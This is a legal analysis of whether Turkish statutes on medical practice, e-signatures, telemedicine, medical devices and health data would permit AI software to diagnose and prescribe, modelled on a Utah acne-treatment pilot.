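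## Would Turkish law allow AI to examine and prescribe?

Turkish law lets a doctor use AI as an aid and then prescribe. It would almost certainly not allow the later stages of the Utah acne pilot, in which software sends a prescription to the pharmacy before any doctor has seen the case. The main obstacle is a 1928 law that reserves treatment for people with a medical diploma, and only parliament can change it.

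### Who may treat patients

The statute is Law No. 1219, Resmî Gazete's *Tababet ve Şuabatı San'atlarının Tarzı İcrasına Dair Kanun* (1928). Article 1 requires a diploma from a medical faculty for anyone who practises medicine in Turkey or treats patients in any way. Under Article 25, a person who treats patients without a diploma faces two to five years in prison and a fine, even if they did not do it for gain. Prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone was hurt, and the patient's consent is no defence. (The wording here is from an undated consolidated text on the Health Ministry's website. Its latest amendments to the articles discussed here date from 2014, so it may not include more recent changes.)

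Additional Article 13 covers the other health professions. Only doctors and dentists may diagnose diseases directly, plan treatment and write prescriptions. An occupational therapist, for example, treats sick people on the basis of a specialist's diagnosis. Dentists may prescribe only the medicines on a list for their field.

Under the same article, mammography technicians check mammograms for signs of cancer and prepare them for the radiologist's decision. METRA, the ministry's mammogram software, does much the same job. Parliament had therefore already allowed someone other than a doctor to sort the images, as long as a radiologist decides what they show.

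None of these provisions mentions software. Read literally, Article 25 punishes a "person" and additional Article 13 restricts "health professionals", and software is neither. Turkish criminal law also forbids courts from extending an offence by analogy, so a defence lawyer could argue that nobody commits a crime when software treats a patient.

That argument would probably fail, though this is an inference from the law's wording. Article 1 covers treatment "in any way", and people at the company decide to offer the treatment and take the money for it. A court could find that those people are treating patients through their software. The case would be harder if the people in charge were doctors, as some of Nolla's advisers are. The court would then have to decide whether a doctor had treated the patient or had only lent a diploma to the product.

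### How a doctor issues an electronic prescription

Most Turkish prescriptions are electronic. The doctor enters the diagnosis and medicines in the hospital or practice software, which sends them to a state system. For insured patients, this is the Social Security Institution's Medula system. Medula applies the insurance rules, some of which depend on the diagnosis and the doctor's specialty. The patient gets a prescription number and shows it at a pharmacy with their identity number.

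The system must identify the prescriber as a registered doctor, so each doctor uses personal credentials. When a doctor signs electronically, Law No. 5070 on electronic signatures applies. It gives a secure electronic signature the same force as a handwritten one, but the signatory must be a natural person with sole control of the signing device.

Nolla's AI could not get this kind of signature. A doctor who left a signing card and PIN with the software would probably break the rule on sole control. Turkey therefore could not simply copy Utah's arrangement, in which prescriptions can be issued under the name of a doctor who has not opened the case.

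A doctor could still sign 50 of the AI's proposals in a row without reading them. The signatures might be technically valid because the doctor made each one, but under Law No. 1219 the doctor would not have treated those 50 patients.

### Treatment at a distance

Until 2022, professional conduct rules barred Turkish doctors from examining, diagnosing or treating patients remotely, according to *Uzaktan Sağlık Hizmetlerinin Sunumu* by the law firm Gün + Partners. During the COVID-19 pandemic private hospitals began to offer online care anyway, and the ministry then drafted rules for it. The final regulation took effect on 10 February 2022. Badur's article on the contract between patient and provider, *Uzaktan Sağlık Hizmeti Sözleşmesi*, notes that it was the first regulation in Turkish law to deal with telemedicine.

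According to Kulular's *Legal Assessment on Online Platforms in the Context of Remote Healthcare Services*, the regulation sets out which remote services are allowed, who may offer them and how the authorities supervise them. A health facility needs the ministry's permission to add remote services. Its staff may then remotely examine patients, advise them and follow up known illnesses, each within the limits of their own profession, but prescribing remains a doctor's task.

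The facility also has to use approved software. The *Uzaktan Sağlık Bilgi Sistemi Kılavuzu*, a guide to remote health information systems, describes secure programs for written, audio or video communication that the ministry has either produced or registered. Authorised outside developers may build them if they meet the ministry's minimum standards. Nolla could in principle apply to register such a system. Registration would approve the app as a channel between the patient and a health professional, who would still have to take part.

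It is less clear how much contact the doctor needs with the patient. In Utah's first stage, two doctors look at the questionnaire and images but do not speak to the patient. The Turkish rules allow written communication, so a doctor may not need a video call, but a doctor who only reads what an app has collected has not communicated with the patient. A cautious Turkish clinic would have the doctor exchange at least a few messages with each patient before prescribing.

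Starting before the law allows it would be far riskier for an AI company than it was for the hospitals that offered remote care, although their example might encourage one to try. The ban on remote care came from professional conduct rules, which rank below statutes, and the ministry adapted the rules after the hospitals had started. The diploma requirement is in a statute that carries a prison sentence, and the ministry could not change it afterwards.

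### Diagnostic software as a medical device

Turkey's 2021 Medical Device Regulation closely follows the European Union's because the two share a customs union. Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is in at least class IIa, the second-lowest of the main risk classes. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously damage someone's health, and in class III if it could kill or cause irreversible harm. An independent testing organisation has to certify any product in class IIa or above.

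Nolla's acne software would probably fall into class IIa, but a regulator worried about missed diseases could argue for IIb. The company started in Norway, which applies the same European rules, so it may already have done some of this work.

A certificate would let Nolla sell the software to Turkish clinics, but it would not entitle anyone to treat patients with it. A company that complied with every device rule could still break Law No. 1219.

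### Health data and automated decisions

Law No. 6698, Turkey's data protection law, gives health data special protection. A company may process it with the patient's explicit consent. Authorised institutions and people with a legal duty of secrecy may process it without consent for diagnosis and treatment. If Nolla stored the photographs in the United States, it would need further safeguards, such as a standard contract that it reports to the data protection authority.

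A service like Nolla's would involve an app company, a clinic, its doctors and probably a cloud provider. *Maintaining Compliance While Healing at a Distance* (2022), an article on Turkish telehealth and data protection, covers how to identify the relevant parties and the duties of each. If nobody settles who is responsible for what before launch, a patient who wants their photographs deleted may not know whom to ask.

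Article 11 of the law lets people object to a result that goes against them if it comes solely from automated analysis of their data. The health ministry's *Kişisel Sağlık Verileri Hakkında Yönetmelik* (2026), a regulation on personal health data, confirms that everyone can use their Article 11 rights by applying to whoever controls the data.

The Turkish right to object protects patients less than the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which in principle gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with serious effects. The Turkish right applies only after the decision, and only if the result is unfavourable. A patient whom the acne app turned away could object, but one who got the wrong cream probably wouldn't think to, because the app had given them what they asked for.

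The rule may change, because the government planned to finish aligning Law No. 6698 with the GDPR by the third quarter of 2026, according to the consulting firm EY's *2025 yılında dijital hukuk alanında yaşanan gelişmeler*. It is unclear whether it did. Even under the GDPR's rule, a company could make an automated decision about a patient's health if the patient explicitly consented and could reach a human. The Utah pilot meets both conditions, so data protection law would complicate a similar Turkish program but not necessarily prevent it.

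### AI legislation in December 2026

Searches found no general AI law in Turkey. In September, Fatih Dönmez, the head of parliament's AI commission, said the country still had to build the legal framework (Anadolu Ajansı, *TBMM Yapay Zeka Araştırma Komisyonu Başkanı Dönmez'den "yapay zeka" değerlendirmesi*). His commission proposed a Turkish AI agency to coordinate this work, according to *TBMM Yapay Zeka Komisyonu Başkanı Dönmez* (2026). A June 2024 bill would have required operators to register high-risk AI systems, but judging by Dönmez's statement, it had not become law.

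TMMOB (2026), the union of Turkish engineers' and architects' chambers, objected in April that the commission's report looked at AI mainly in terms of growth, competitiveness and administrative efficiency. It wanted more attention to professional autonomy, privacy and public oversight. Doctors could raise the same points about prescribing software, although TMMOB does not speak for them.

The government's current policy is the *Türkiye Yapay Zekâ Eylem Planı* (Sanayi ve Teknoloji Bakanlığı, 2026), an action plan for 2026–2030. It took effect through a presidential circular published on 18 August 2026, according to the law firm Moroğlu Arseven's *The Presidential Circular on the Türkiye Artificial Intelligence Action Plan Was Published*. The plan lists 16 actions, and its outline of them does not mention prescribing.

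The plan promises AI pilot programmes in priority fields such as health, energy and manufacturing. It also aims for regulatory sandboxes in at least five priority sectors. Its summary does not name them, but health is an obvious candidate. The plan requires technical tests of safety and performance before a "high-impact" system goes live and again at each major update. An AI that prescribes should count as high-impact. Testing at each update would be useful in Utah too, because approval of one version of a program is weak evidence that the next is safe and works well.

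Health Minister Kemal Memişoğlu announced separate rules on rights on 17 October. Their name translates as the Regulation on Rights and Communication in Health, and he said they were nearly finished, A Haber reported. The planned electronic consent and digital applications do not involve AI. Electronic consent might one day make an app like Nolla's easier to run, but a patient cannot consent to treatment by someone without a diploma.

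### The acne pilot in Turkey, step by step

Suppose Nolla opened its service in Ankara, and Elif, an invented 27-year-old with moderate acne, downloaded the app. The table applies these laws to each step. Much of it is inference, because the laws were not written for such a service.

| Step | Permitted | Barred | What would have to change for AI to do it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire and face scan | The app collects the data with Elif's explicit consent | Sending the data abroad without safeguards | Nothing |
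| Diagnosis | Certified software advises a doctor | The software makes the diagnosis | Law No. 1219 |
| Choice of medicine | The software suggests a cream to a doctor | The software decides on the cream | Law No. 1219 |
| Signature | A doctor signs after judging the case | The software signs, or uses a doctor's signature | Law No. 1219, and either Law No. 5070 or the prescription rules |
| Dispensing | A pharmacist supplies the cream on a doctor's prescription | A pharmacist accepts the AI's own order | The rules on prescriptions and pharmacies |
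| Liability | Elif sues the doctor, the clinic or the company | Elif sues the software | Nothing, though a clear rule would help |

The app could probably tell Elif that her photographs suggest acne and that she should see a dermatologist. That would be similar to *Neyim Var?*, the ministry's symptom guide. If it told her that she had moderate acne and should use tretinoin every evening, it would be making a diagnosis and planning treatment. Turkish law has no precise boundary between these two messages. Adding "this is not medical advice" to the second message would not help a company much, since Article 1 covers treatment in any form.

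A version of Utah's first stage could be legal in Turkey. The reviewing doctors would need the right to practise there and a job at a facility with permission for remote care. They would also have to reach their own decision about Elif. They could legally look at the AI's proposal first, even though this may influence them.

The second stage would be illegal because a doctor would review Elif's case only after the pharmacy had received the prescription. It would be illegal even if the doctor later agreed with every choice. The third stage would be an even clearer violation because a doctor might never review most patients' cases.

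Elif would have to collect the cream from a pharmacy because Turkish law bans online sales of medicines. Under the pharmacy law, Resmî Gazete's *Eczacılar ve Eczaneler Hakkında Kanun* (1953), a pharmacist's job includes telling patients about problems with their medicines, which could help if the tretinoin irritated her skin. But, as in Utah, the pharmacist could not tell from the doctor's name on the prescription who had made the decision.

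Nolla would also have to advertise differently. Article 24 of Law No. 1219 allows doctors to announce their address, consulting hours and specialty, but bans them from any other advertising. A Turkish doctor who put their name to Nolla's American slogan about treatment from $4.99 a month would risk a fine.

If the cream harmed Elif, she would have a fairly ordinary claim against a doctor who had approved it. Turkish law generally treats the agreement between doctor and patient as a contract of mandate, which obliges the doctor to take proper care but not to cure the patient. The Code of Obligations normally requires someone who accepts a mandate to carry it out personally, so a doctor who let software decide might be in breach of contract even if the software was usually right. Doctors must also carry liability insurance, so there should be money to compensate her.

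A claim against Nolla as the maker of the software would be less certain. The product safety law, No. 7223, makes manufacturers liable for damage from products that break the safety rules. It defines a product in terms of substances and goods, so the company's lawyers could argue that an app is neither. Parliament could settle this with a one-sentence amendment, which would be worthwhile even if AI never prescribes, because doctors already rely on diagnostic software.

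### Could a Turkish authority suspend the rule for one company?

Utah's legislature gave two state offices the power to relax the licensing rules for a company. No comparable power was found in Turkey. Under the Turkish constitution, a ministry's regulations must comply with statutes, and only a statute can create a crime or a penalty. A presidential decree cannot cover a matter that a statute already regulates expressly. So neither the health minister nor the president could excuse Nolla from Articles 1 and 25.

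The action plan does not change this, because it rests on a circular, which ranks below a statute. Under the plan, a National AI Board reporting to the president will approve yearly plans and settle disputes between institutions over their powers, but that authority does not extend to suspending a criminal law. The plan mentions "supporting" changes to legislation alongside its sandboxes, so its drafters may expect to need parliament's help.

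Parliament has made exceptions to Law No. 1219 before. Since 2014, Article 3 has let the ministry permit people it has trained to perform circumcisions under a doctor's supervision in extraordinary and exceptional cases. The article also allows trained soldiers and special operations police to give emergency treatment where no health staff are available. These exceptions are for trained people in unusual circumstances, so a company would have trouble applying them to an acne app.

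Still, they show what a Turkish version of Utah's sandbox might look like. Parliament could add a paragraph that lets the ministry authorise a named AI system for a named condition and a limited time. The paragraph would have to protect participants from prosecution under Article 25. It should also make a particular doctor or company accountable for each prescription, which Utah has not done very convincingly.

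Turkey could collect much of the evidence without changing the law. Clinical trials with volunteers are already legal if an ethics committee and the health authorities approve, so researchers could compare the AI's choices with those of a dermatologist who does all the prescribing. Parliament could then use the results to decide whether the question is worth considering.

Any official move towards AI prescribing would probably appear first in a policy document. The action plan provides for a health-sector roadmap that will cover the sector's legislative needs and priority uses of AI. A proposal to amend Law No. 1219 for prescribing software would belong in that roadmap.
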